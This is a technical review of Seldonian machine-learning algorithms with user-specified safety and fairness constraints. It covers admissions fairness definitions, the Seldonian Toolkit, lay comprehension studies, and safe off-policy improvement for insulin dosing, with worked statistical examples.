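The developers have partly addressed the complaint that refusals come with no explanation. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*, programmers can now retrieve the upper limits that the safety test computed, which show which demand failed and by how much. If a limit keeps falling as the user adds data, more data will probably help. If it settles above zero, the demand may be the problem. Interpreting these limits still takes some understanding of statistics.

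### What nobody can type

Typed expressions work only for harms that can be measured from the data, which must include each student's group. Some definitions also need information that an admissions office rarely has. The supplement to the *Science* paper lists delayed impact, which concerns whether a decision that looks fair now harms a group later. Measuring it requires records of how people fared over time. The supplement also lists metric fairness, under which similar students should receive similar predictions. This requires a formula for how similar two students are, which may be harder to write than a definition of unfairness.

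*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) gives the more striking example of a chess robot that broke a child's finger. Anyone can see that this should not happen, but a non-expert could hardly write the mathematical expression to rule it out. The developers say their software should still let users specify such behaviour, and for reinforcement learning it has come some way towards this. According to the *Changelog*, it supports any number of additional reward signals, which users can refer to in their constraints. A person could therefore mark bad episodes and limit how often they occur, although someone must first store those marks as a reward.

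### Learning only from the people who got in

The Brazilian data contain grades only for people who enrolled. A university screening applicants would also need to know how the others would have done, just as a lender would need to know whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. Researchers call this kind of task a contextual bandit. The system sees some information about each person, picks one action, and learns only how that action turned out.

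Metevier and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, extended the Seldonian approach to logs of past decisions with an algorithm called RobinHood. It accepts several fairness definitions at once and lets users construct their own. They prove that the probability of it returning an unfair policy is no higher than the user allows. They also prove that if a fair policy exists, the probability that the algorithm returns no policy goes to zero as the data grow. A user who repeatedly gets no policy despite plenty of data therefore has some reason to suspect that the fairness requirements are impossible to meet.

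They tested RobinHood on a tutoring system (with a user study), on German credit data and on the criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica released. In each case it found fair policies that performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

The guarantee requires more records when the algorithm learns from such logs. The usual way to judge a new policy from old records is to reweight them. If the old system approved a certain kind of applicant 10% of the time and the new policy always would, each recorded approval counts ten times, to represent the nine refused applicants as well. This can widen the range of the values tenfold, and under Hoeffding's inequality a tenfold range requires a hundred times as many records. If the old system never approved such applicants, reweighting can't help because there are no approvals to reweight.

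A more recent paper, *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), objects to RobinHood's black-box optimisation (a trial-and-error search for good settings) and its high-probability guarantee. It argues that they make RobinHood hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data and might force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The objection to the search seems fixable, since the replication of the grade experiment used a form of gradient descent instead and needed slightly less data, probably as a result. The objection to the guarantee is harder to resolve, because high confidence requires more data or more refusals. The paper raises these points in a short review of earlier work, and we would want a direct comparison before judging how severe the trade-offs are.

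### The Seldonian Toolkit and other fairness software

Hoag and colleagues built the Toolkit to make these methods usable outside the group that invented them. It consists of a library that trains and tests models, a second library that compares them with other methods, and a graphical interface that runs in a web browser. In the interface, users build a constraint by dragging and dropping rates, groups and arithmetic operators, or by editing one of five ready-made fairness definitions. They set δ separately for each constraint and can impose as many constraints as they like.

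The comparison library charts accuracy, solution rate and failure rate. In one demonstration with invented house prices, the constraint required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary regression always violated this constraint, while the Seldonian model never did. However, the Seldonian model was less accurate, and the algorithm needed data on about 1,000 houses before it could return a model. Charts like these would help a user decide whether a limit is worth the lower accuracy and the need for more data, if someone runs the experiment for them.

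Hoag and colleagues describe the Toolkit's algorithms as "provably safe and fair". This is an overstatement because, as *Tutorial E* explains, the Toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, whose guarantees are approximate. The loan tutorial by Seldonian ML also states openly that it uses the t-test. But a hiring manager who read only Hoag and colleagues' description would not learn the difference between Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues had asked designers to make clear.

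In 2023, Hoag and colleagues compared the Toolkit with Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and several other packages. They concluded that the other packages help people evaluate trade-offs but do not train models with high-confidence guarantees, and cited two literature reviews that found such guarantees only in Seldonian algorithms. That finding is now out of date, because *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, the 2024 paper that measured the effect of ignoring group labels, also offers guarantees that hold for limited data and any distribution.

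A programmer could also combine the Toolkit's approach with an ordinary fairness library by training a classifier with Fairlearn on one part of the records, running the safety test on the rest and discarding the classifier if it fails. This would combine Fairlearn's accuracy on small data sets with a guarantee, but would occasionally leave the programmer without a classifier. Thomas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that Fairlearn could become a component of a Seldonian algorithm.

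Since the Toolkit's first release in September 2022, its developers have added support for neural networks, decision trees, random forests and predictions with more than two classes. It remains early software. The training library had reached version 0.8.11 by January 2024, according to *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, a listing on the package tracker Libraries.io. The library's page on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, labels every version below 1.0 a pre-release. The project's website was still online in September 2026.

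There are some signs of use beyond the original group. In *Example: Fairness for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction*, Lacy used the Toolkit to predict whether breast cancer will return, with a fairness constraint based on menopausal status, and was among the winners of a 2023 student competition. Hoag and colleagues also mention six groups of graduate students, all computer scientists, who were trying out the software and giving feedback. They expect doctors and hiring managers to define the constraints and software engineers to build them into a system, but they report no trial in which a doctor or hiring manager defined one.

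## How well lay people understand and choose definitions of unfairness

In the grade experiments, the algorithm enforced whichever of five definitions of fairness the user typed. This protects students only if the user types the right one. To do that, the user has to understand a stated definition, apply it to a case, and choose the one that matches their own view of the harm. Researchers have tested each of these abilities in people without technical training, and a person may have one without the others.

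### Equal shares or equal chances

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a university with 90 places, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would reach an average grade of 3.0. The university can choose between two classifiers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reach 3.0 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal-shares classifier admits | 45, of whom 42 would reach 3.0 | 45, of whom 38 would reach 3.0 |
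| Equal-chances classifier admits | 52, of whom 48 would reach 3.0 | 38, of whom 32 would reach 3.0 |

Both classifiers admit 80 people who would succeed and 10 who would not, and both reject 20 who would have succeeded, so accuracy is not a reason to choose one over the other.

The equal-shares classifier satisfies demographic parity because it admits 45% of each group. But it admits 95% of the capable men and only 70% of the capable women, so it fails equal opportunity by a wide margin. The equal-chances classifier satisfies equal opportunity because it admits 80% of the capable applicants in each group. But it admits 52% of all women and 38% of all men, so it fails demographic parity under a limit of ten percentage points.

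A user who can only recognize unfairness by seeing it would probably object to the equal-chances classifier, because its admissions list visibly has 52 women and 38 men. The equal-shares classifier turns away 18 capable women, but they are not on the list, and nobody will learn what grades they would have earned. Neither kind of unfairness shows in a single record, since a rejected woman's file looks the same under both classifiers. The user therefore can't mark unfair cases one at a time, the way they could mark days of dangerously low blood sugar.

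To choose a definition, this user has to decide what explains the difference between 60 and 40. If it reflects preparation that the university ought to reward, equal chances for capable applicants seem the natural choice. If the men went to worse schools or the grading favours women, the user may prefer equal shares.

They could also demand both. The university would then admit the same 52 women and 52 men, of whom 32 would reach 3.0 and 20 would not. Both gaps would be zero, but the university would need 14 more places, all for men who would fall short, and mistakes would rise from 30 to 44. It would admit 33% of the men who would fall short and 10% of the women who would, a gap above the limit of 0.2 on predictive equality from the grade experiments. An algorithm given only the first two demands might return such a classifier without warning.

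### Understanding a stated definition

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether ordinary people understand definitions like these. They recruited participants from an online panel, aiming to roughly match the US population in education and ethnicity. They stated each definition in plain words as a rule that a manager had to follow, and gave examples.

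Nine questions tested comprehension. Some were about what the rule implies, such as whether it always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (demographic parity does not). Others required people to apply the rule. In one version, a teacher gives lollipops to 10 of the 100 pupils whose parents are artists, and the participant must work out how many of the 200 other pupils have to get one.

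In the first study, 147 people answered questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 out of 9 right, compared with about 4 for someone guessing every answer. In the second study, 349 participants each saw one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity based on false negative rates, or equal opportunity based on false positive rates. After the researchers dropped questions that did not fit with the rest, the average score was 53%. By a rough calculation, someone guessing would have scored about 40%.

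People had the most trouble with the rule about false negative rates. After adjustment for education, they scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity. Part of this difference may come from the test, since the researchers kept only four of the nine questions for that rule, and those four were somewhat harder to guess. But several participants also wrote that they didn't see why an employer would turn away qualified candidates at all. This difficulty matters for the Seldonian interface because UMass Amherst's example of a typed constraint uses false negative rates.

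Education made a difference too. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

Half of the participants in the second study said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the stated rule. These participants were also worse at explaining the rule, so Saha and colleagues conclude that they had failed to understand it rather than rejected it. A user of a Seldonian algorithm could make the same mistake by selecting a definition and assuming it matches their own view of fairness. The algorithm would then enforce the selected definition instead of the one the user had in mind, and its guarantee would still hold for the selected definition.

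Asking users whether they understand a definition is not a reliable safeguard. In the second study, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. Asking whether they agree does not help much either, because a user who accepts a proposed definition may not have understood it. In the first study, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The second study found a much weaker relation in the same direction.

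### Applying a definition with help from software

Software can do much of the work of applying a definition. *Help or Hinder?* (2023) compared two versions of a system that combines several rankings into one. Participants were notably more accurate on fairness tasks when the system displayed fairness measures, but their explanations also revealed risks in displaying them.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, measured understanding as well as performance. They built FairAware, a dashboard that rates a job-matching system on four fairness measures, with names such as "group balance" for demographic parity. They built common biases into synthetic job-seeker data so they could check participants' answers. Thirty-five human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard in online sessions of about an hour.

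Each participant picked an attribute, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group, and 14 were wrong.

Most participants found the right group, but apparently not because they understood the measures. The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Neither score predicted who would find the right group, but the time spent on the task did. The dashboard calculated the measures, combined them into one score and showed which groups came out worst, so participants could read off the answer.

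This result partly supports the Seldonian division of labour, but the participants could see only the harms that the four measures captured. In the university example, a dashboard that showed only demographic parity would lead every careful user to the same conclusion, which would be wrong for anyone who cares about equal chances.

### Choosing by example and choosing by definition

Users might not need to understand any definition if software could infer one from their judgments. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) built a procedure for doing this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, though for research rather than as an interface. They showed each participant ten imaginary people, their true outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, the software updated the probability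 that the participant was following each of four definitions and chose the next pair of algorithms to distinguish the remaining candidates. In simulations, the procedure identified a definition in about 20 questions, compared with at least 600 when questions were chosen at random.

One hundred people judged predictions of crime, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. Demographic parity best matched the judgments of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the hypotheses that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Both hypotheses were wrong, which is a reason not to rely on experts' guesses about what lay people consider unfair.

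The procedure is appealing for the Seldonian framework because the user only has to point out what seems unfair, and the software works out g. But demographic parity is the only one of the four definitions that participants can judge without looking at the true outcomes. A participant who compares only the predictions, whether on principle or to save effort, will therefore appear to support demographic parity.

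To make the other definitions easier to use, Srivastava and colleagues tried a version that calculated and displayed the disparity under each definition. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They describe this as a majority, which is true of the two scenarios together but not of cancer alone. When they removed demographic parity from the candidate definitions and tested 50 people per scenario, about half the participants matched no definition.

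In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained the definitions instead, and got almost the opposite result. They analysed the choices of 26 people without AI expertise, each of whom spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype that assessed a credit-rating model. The participants picked the features on which the model should not discriminate, matched each feature with a definition, and said how much unfairness they would accept. The prototype gave a plain-language description of each definition, along with its calculation, strengths and limitations. Participants could also invent their own definitions.

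The 26 participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a definition, and none used demographic parity. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 pairings), followed by definitions of their own (28) and equal opportunity (20). In the prototype, counterfactual fairness means that a decision stays the same if only one feature, such as an applicant's age, changes. Twenty participants used different definitions for different features.

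We think the two studies most likely got different results because they asked people in different ways. People who compare two sets of predictions notice the shares, while those who spend two hours on definitions and individual applicants start to think about who deserves a loan. Other differences could also explain the results, including the subject matter, the definitions on offer (Srivastava and colleagues included none that compare individuals), and Luo and colleagues' small, highly educated sample.

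People may also choose a poor definition even after a careful explanation. Under the prototype's definition of counterfactual fairness, a model that never receives an applicant's age automatically satisfies it for age. The least-squares line in the résumé problem satisfies it for group membership for the same reason, despite its gap between the groups. Participants often chose this definition because they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features. A lender who chose it for that reason could get a model that is guaranteed to be fair by this definition but still has a large gap between groups.

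One participant wrongly thought that a model that met either counterfactual fairness or consistency, which requires similar people to get the same result, would also meet the other. A model that ignores age can still accept one applicant and reject a similar one who falls just below the cut-off. Luo and colleagues did not test comprehension, so nobody knows how many of the 128 choices were based on similar mistakes.

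People's choices also depend on why they think the groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a study with 85 participants, people favoured equal accuracy across groups when the groups performed equally well or when participants had no information about performance. Their judgments also varied with the size of a disparity and what they thought had caused it. The user in the university example faced the same decision about the 60 women and 40 men. An expression made of error rates has no term for the cause of a difference, so the user has to consider the cause before picking the expression.

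*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this whole line of research assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. This matters for Srivastava and colleagues, who argue that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. It matters less for the Seldonian framework, which is meant only to carry out the user's instruction. But users do need a settled view to express, and these studies suggest that many people form their view while answering the questions.

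### How strict a limit people set

Choosing how much unfairness to tolerate looks easier than choosing a definition of it, because most people are used to percentages. Luo and colleagues asked participants for the most unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. The averages were 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others. Each average comes from only five people, but both limits are far stricter than the ten percentage points that developers commonly allow or the 20% allowed by the US legal benchmark.

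Being strict had no drawback for these participants, but the user of a Seldonian algorithm needs more data to satisfy a stricter limit. Suppose the user limits the gap between two groups' rates, δ is 5%, and the safety test uses Hoeffding's inequality. A limit of 10 percentage points then requires at least 880 people from each group in the test, and a limit of 3.2 points requires about 8,600. The credit data in the study contain only 1,000 applicants, so a lender using those data and the 3.2-point limit would always receive No Solution Found.

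A reasonable limit also depends on how much it reduces accuracy. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms. One was 94% accurate overall, but 99% for men and 89% for women. Another was 86% accurate for both, and the third lay in between. More people put accuracy ahead of equality when a mistake could shorten a patient's life than when it concerned the severity of flu. The participants could make this judgment because they saw the alternatives side by side, whereas someone who sets ε before the algorithm has produced any model has no alternatives to compare.

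### Whether experts in other fields do better

The framework's defenders can reply that online panels are the wrong test, because Thomas and colleagues intend the framework for experts in other fields. A hiring manager, for example, has more than an hour to think, a stake in the result and some knowledge of the consequences of a wrong decision. This reply is partly persuasive, although the 2017 paper defined users much more broadly.

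FairAware provides some evidence on whether professional knowledge helps, because half of its participants worked in HR. They did not differ significantly from the job seekers in understanding or in finding the worst-treated group. Among the HR employees, years of experience had no significant relation to success. With 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Still, if professional knowledge made fairness measures easy to understand, the results should have shown some sign of it.

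Experience may also make people too confident. Across all participants, prior familiarity with fairness metrics correlated at 0.51 with how well people thought they understood the dashboard, but at only 0.20 with how well they actually did. Verheyden and colleagues recommend putting short comprehension questions in the software, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one measure got worse. Even specialists make mistakes with these definitions. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" so that values below 0.8 suggest discrimination, but later write that a high ratio indicates unfairness.

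Domain expertise probably helps more with choosing a definition than with understanding one, since a loan officer knows which applicants a bad rule would hurt. But the officer's preferred definition may not be among the options. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred definitions that compare groups, while domain experts cared mainly about fairness between individuals. All five definitions in the grade experiments compare groups.

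*EARN Fairness* also lets people choose a definition together. In its study, eighteen people without AI knowledge first explored the definitions and stated their preferences individually, then met in teams to review the definitions and negotiate a shared choice. This process would suit an admissions office or a hospital better than a single user, although a team can also agree on a definition that its members misunderstand.

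None of these studies used the Seldonian interface. A brief search found no test in which people without technical training typed a behavioural constraint or built one by drag and drop, and no study in which a language model helped people choose a fairness definition. A useful test would ask hiring managers to describe a harm in their own words, build a constraint against it, and then judge the fairness of classifiers like the two in the university example. If a manager's constraint accepted a classifier that the manager called unfair, the interface would have failed, even if the algorithm enforced the constraint perfectly.

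## Adjusting insulin doses when the user can only recognise a bad day

A doctor, a parent or the patient can tell from one day's glucose trace whether blood sugar dropped dangerously low. Unfairness in a classifier, by contrast, can't be seen in a single student's file, which is why users had to choose among definitions of it. If people without technical expertise can steer any learning method, they should be able to steer one that adjusts insulin doses.

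In type 1 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into muscle and liver. Many patients inject insulin before meals and use a bolus calculator to work out the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high (hyperglycaemia), which does long-term damage, while too much makes it low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma and death.

For the reinforcement learning experiment in their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues used a simple calculator:

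dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrate / CR.

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a target of 108, and carbohydrate is the grams of it in the meal. CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. Both differ from person to person, and a policy sets a value for each. If a patient's blood sugar is on target before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 gives a dose of 6 units and a CR of 8.5 gives about 7. For the simulated patient in the experiment, a CR near 10 was close to ideal, while a CR near 8.5 often led to hypoglycaemia.

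A doctor cannot look up how the settings will affect a patient. Thomas and colleagues ran 44,000 simulations to chart their effect on one patient, and days with the same settings still varied a great deal. But a doctor can recognise a bad result. In the interface UMass Amherst describes, a medical researcher looks at blood sugar traces from past days and marks the days when the level fell below the threshold for hypoglycaemia. Each marked day counts as −1 and every other day as 0, so the constraint from the start of the report requires the new policy's rate of bad days to be no higher than the old policy's.

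### Testing a new policy on old days

No patient has yet used the new policy, so the algorithm evaluates it from days under the old one. It uses importance sampling, as RobinHood did with logs of past decisions. The method weights each day by how likely the new policy is to make that day's choice, relative to the old policy.

Suppose the old policy chooses a cautious or a strong setting each morning with equal probability. The new policy would choose the cautious setting 80% of the time. A cautious day gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a strong day gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The patient has recorded three days.

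| Day | Setting | Bad day? | Weight | Weighted bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | No | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Strong | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Cautious | No | 1.6 | 0 |

Under the old policy, one day in three was bad, or 33%. The estimate for the new policy is 0.4/3, or 13%.

This estimate is right on average. If cautious days go wrong with probability p and strong days with probability q, the average weighted count per day is 0.5 × 1.6 × p + 0.5 × 0.4 × q = 0.8p + 0.2q, which is exactly the new policy's rate of bad days. But with only three days, the estimate is very noisy. If the bad day had been day 1 instead of day 2, the estimate would have been 53%. Three bad cautious days would have given an impossible 160%. The algorithm therefore needs a margin of error around the estimate. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) had worked out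 how to calculate one for policies that nobody had yet tried.

The noise grows quickly when a policy makes many choices in a row, because the weights multiply. If the patient drew a setting before each of three meals and got the cautious one every time, the day's weight would be 1.6³, or about 4. After 30 such draws it would be more than a million, and a single record could determine the whole estimate.

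Thomas and colleagues avoided this by drawing the settings once a day. In their experiment, a doctor proposes ranges for CR (8.5 to 11) and CF (10 to 15). Under the old policy, the calculator uses a random pair from these ranges each day. A new policy draws the pair from a smaller rectangle inside the same ranges. The algorithm therefore searches among probability distributions over policies, and each day has only one weight.

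The researchers gave the algorithm 27 such rectangles, each covering a quarter of the original area. For these rectangles, their version of importance sampling simplifies to giving each day a weight of 1 if its settings fell inside the rectangle and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares the average harm on the days inside the rectangle with the average on all days. After 75 days, a rectangle would contain about 19 days. A doctor could follow this comparison without knowing any statistics, and could also see which doses the new policy might recommend.

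However, the patient has to take randomly varied doses for months, because if the settings never varied, the records would contain nothing about the alternatives. The doctor's ranges in this experiment also included settings that often caused hypoglycaemia, so the patient would have lived through some of the bad days that the algorithm learned to avoid. Basu, Kondrup and colleagues note in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning a patient's policy from scratch takes extensive exploration, which is often impractical. They start instead from what a model has learned on other virtual patients.

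### The simulator study

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for insulin treatments. They simulated one adult who ate three meals of random size at random times each day. They ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year, with δ set to 5%. The algorithm used Student's t-test, so it was quasi-Seldonian.

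They compared it with the same algorithm without the constraint, which returned the rectangle with the best estimated score. That score already discouraged low blood sugar, penalising a reading below target twice as heavily as one equally far above it. The unconstrained algorithm still often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, because it relied on noisy estimates. A heavier penalty would not have reliably fixed this, since with little data the algorithm sometimes returned policies that were worse even by its own score.

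The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It made its first improvements with one month of data, and with five months it always found one. (The supplement gives five months as roughly 180 days, which is closer to six, and the 2017 version of the study reported three to six months.)

By the rule for clean records, 200 trials without a violation put the failure rate below 1.5%, within the promised 5%. But a trial also counts as a success when the algorithm refuses to return a policy. The algorithm only began to return policies frequently at about 75 days, so most of the successes before then were refusals.

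The unconstrained version also became safe in 95% of its runs at roughly 75 days, so a doctor who ignored its advice until then and followed it afterwards would have done about as well. But without the simulator, nobody could have known to wait 75 days. The safety test used the patient's own records to find the right time to start, which is a real help to a user who knows no statistics.

Thomas and colleagues also helped the algorithm by giving it an approximate model of the patient, which reduced the noise in its estimates. The model was a poor guide to treatment, since the settings that worked best in the model caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the patient. Without the model, violations did occur, though still in well under 5% of runs.

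In further experiments, the researchers tested all ten of the simulator's virtual adults with four definitions of harm, running each combination 32 times. They report failure rates well below 5% throughout. But even with no failures, 32 runs can only show that the failure rate is below 8.9%, so these experiments cannot confirm the promise for any single patient. If none of the ten patients had a failure, their 320 runs together would put the average failure rate below 1%.

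### A formula in place of the marks

In this study, the constraint used a formula, and nobody marked any days. The simulator applied the formula to every minute of every day, giving each minute with blood sugar below 108 a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall.

This is a much more technical way to describe harm than pointing at a bad trace, and the choice of formula matters. The formula penalises a reading of 90, even though the study's threshold for hypoglycaemia is 70. One minute at 50 counts about as much as ten minutes at 90. A new policy could therefore satisfy the constraint while adding almost three minutes a day at a dangerous 50, if it also removed 30 minutes at a harmless 90.

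The researchers also tried the share of the day spent at or below 70, which is closer to what a doctor would mark. The algorithm still worked but needed more data, probably because most minutes now scored zero and provided no information. A single yes-or-no mark for each day provides even less information.

Suppose that a user marks each of 150 days as bad or not, and that the algorithm in the published pseudocode tests 27 candidates with δ at 5%, as in the experiment but without the approximate model. The outcome then depends mainly on how many days the user marked as bad.

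| Days marked bad | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passes every candidate |
| 1 to 8 | Rejects every candidate, even one with no bad days |
| 9 or more | Can pass a candidate with a good enough record |

The middle row follows from the algorithm allowing for the chance that the old policy is better than its record suggests. With eight or fewer bad days on record, this allowance is so large that the algorithm's low estimate of the old policy's rate of bad days is below zero, which no candidate can beat. If 4% of days are bad, the patient needs about 225 days of records before even a perfect candidate has a reasonable chance of passing.

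The first row shows the t-test's problem with clean records. The 150 identical marks have no spread, so the algorithm treats the old policy and all 27 candidates as perfectly safe.

The study shows that the algorithm can keep a detailed measure of harm from rising in a simulated patient. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm would work when the user can only recognise bad days.

### No worse than before, on average

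The constraint is relative, so how well it protects the patient depends on the doctor's starting range. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much worse starting range, which caused more of both high and low blood sugar. The algorithm easily found policies that reduced both. But a policy can satisfy the constraint and still cause hypoglycaemia often. A patient who hears that the new settings are "safe" would probably not realise that this means only that they are no worse than the old ones.

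A user could instead ask for an absolute limit, such as one bad day in 100, by setting g to the new policy's rate of bad days minus 0.01. But if the algorithm returns no new policy, the patient stays on the old one, which may itself break the limit. Staying on the old policy always satisfies the relative constraint, which only requires a rate no worse than the old policy's.

The comparison also allows mistakes to persist. If the doctor runs the algorithm every month and one run returns a worse policy, the next run only has to match the worse one. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, which are limits that stay valid however often someone checks them, might keep the total risk below δ over any number of runs, but they leave this to future work.

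The constraint also applies to an average over days, so it doesn't limit how bad any single day can be. Suppose the old policy causes 40 mildly low days in 1,000, and the new one causes 25 mildly low days and 5 that end in a coma. If the user marks all bad days alike, the new policy passes because it has fewer bad days in total. The user could give the severe days a larger negative number, but would then have to decide how many mild days equal one coma. The framework is meant to spare users this kind of weighting, although here the weighting is between two harms rather than between a harm and the main objective.

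The constraint also doesn't cover harms the user did not mention. In the main experiment, the new policies increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues prohibited any increase in that time, the algorithm returned no new policy on any run. They checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either broke the new constraint or lowered the score, so returning none was correct. With the same constraint, the algorithm usually returned no new policy for eight of the ten virtual adults. A doctor who named only low blood sugar would have received a new policy and might not have noticed the trade-off until later.

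In one respect, though, the guarantee is stronger than the evidence doctors normally have, because the constraint applies to one patient and uses that patient's own records. A clinical trial shows that a treatment works better on average across many people, some of whom may do worse.

### Harms that almost never happen

The most serious outcomes are usually rare, so one person's records contain very few of them. A modest improvement takes a long time to confirm even when the harm is fairly common. If 4% of days are bad under the old policy and 3% under the new one, a direct comparison needs about 1,800 days, or almost five years, under each policy to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the new one is no worse.

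To support the claim that a harm happens less than once in 1,000 days, the rule for clean records requires about 3,000 days without a single occurrence. This is more than eight years, even if the patient uses the new policy the whole time. If the algorithm has to judge the policy from old records and only a quarter of the days fall inside its rectangle, it needs about 12,000 days, or 33 years. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes inefficient use of the fact that a clean record has no bad days, would need about 1.5 million days.

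The t-test would not require any of this. Suppose the harm occurs once in 1,000 days under the old policy, and all the danger lies in one of the 27 rectangles, where the harm is four times as common. Over 150 days, the patient would have an 86% chance of no bad days. In that case, the algorithm would pass every candidate, including the dangerous one, and would return the dangerous one if it had the best estimated score. The failure probability could therefore be 86%, although the user asked for 5%.

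An exact limit for yes-or-no outcomes would prevent this. It would replace the false clearance with a refusal, which is safer but no more helpful to the patient. Designers who let users tick a box for bad days should at least avoid the t-test when the user has ticked almost none.

Pooling patients would help with the amount of data. A thousand people could supply 3,000 days in three days. But the result would then hold for the average patient, and an individual who reacts unusually would lose the personal guarantee. It would also miss harms that build up slowly. Repeated mild hypoglycaemia, for instance, makes people less able to notice the next episode, and three days per person would not show this. (Such changes in the patient also undermine the assumption that future days resemble past ones.)

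Even a person who can recognise a rare and terrible outcome perfectly cannot steer the algorithm by marking past records, because the records almost never contain that outcome. Users could instead mark warning signs, such as any glucose reading below 70, which are common enough to learn from. But choosing a good warning sign takes medical knowledge, and the guarantee would apply only to the sign, not the harm itself.

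### Who supplied everything else

In the supplement, Thomas and colleagues claim that people can use their algorithm without further data analysis, training in statistics or detailed knowledge of the problem. The user only has to recognise undesirable behaviour and choose δ.

Besides a way to recognise a bad day, the algorithm requires the old policy as a known probability distribution, a score to maximise, and a list of candidates. According to the supplement, it is mainly useful to someone who "has a few ideas" about how to improve the old policy. In the experiment, a program generated the 27 rectangles, and the researchers took the score from an earlier thesis. The imagined doctor supplied only the ranges for CR and CF.

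These choices limit what the user can achieve. The calculator ignores insulin that is still active from an earlier injection, so no setting of CR and CF can account for it. If every policy of this form is bad for a particular patient, the algorithm can only pick the least bad one or return none.

Thomas and colleagues advise that a system for clinical use should probably account for active insulin and exercise, and might also adjust the target and the background dose. It could use a neural network, but the user would then receive a long list of numbers instead of two readable ranges. They leave practitioners to decide whether a slight rise in mild hypoglycaemia is acceptable in exchange for a large fall in high blood sugar, and what "slight", "mild" and "large" mean. They also list as an open problem how an algorithm could show people understandable evidence that its policy is safe.

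The ease-of-use claim would be fairer if it said that a doctor without statistical training can state the prohibition once a technical team has built everything around it. This is still useful, because the doctor could later change the prohibition without asking the team to retune a penalty.

### From one limit to several

The diabetes algorithm grew out of earlier work in which poor performance was the only harm users could forbid. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a minimum average return and a failure probability. Their algorithm had the same design as the later regression algorithm.

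They compared three ways of computing the margin. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, a margin that assumed nothing about the shape of the data allowed improvements after 900 runs, and choosing the candidate more carefully reduced this to 400. In a version that repeated the process as new data arrived, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, needed as few as 50 runs. The error rate on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%, and there were no errors in a small grid world or in an advertising problem that used data from a large company.

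The 2015 paper also points to a trap for anyone who turns a good score into a mark for harm. Importance weights are occasionally enormous, and a small sample usually misses the largest ones. When scores are positive, missing them makes a policy look worse than it is, so the t-test tends to be too cautious. When bad days score −1 and good days 0, missing them makes the policy look safer than it is. Scoring good days 1 and bad days 0 would reverse the error. To a user the two schemes look the same. (The diabetes experiment escaped this problem because all its weights were 0 or 1.)

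With only a single minimum on the return, a policy can improve the total while doing more of one harm. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to several measures at once. The user still weights the measures to say what to improve, but the new policy must do at least as well as the old one on each measure. Badly chosen weights then miss a chance to improve the policy without making any measure worse.

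One of the two methods tested uses importance sampling, as in the earlier work. The other stays close to the old policy where there are few records and changes it more freely where there are many. In 100 random grid worlds with pits to avoid, an ordinary learner that used only the weighted total often made one of the measures worse, no matter how much data it had. Both new methods kept their failure rates below the chosen limit of 10%.

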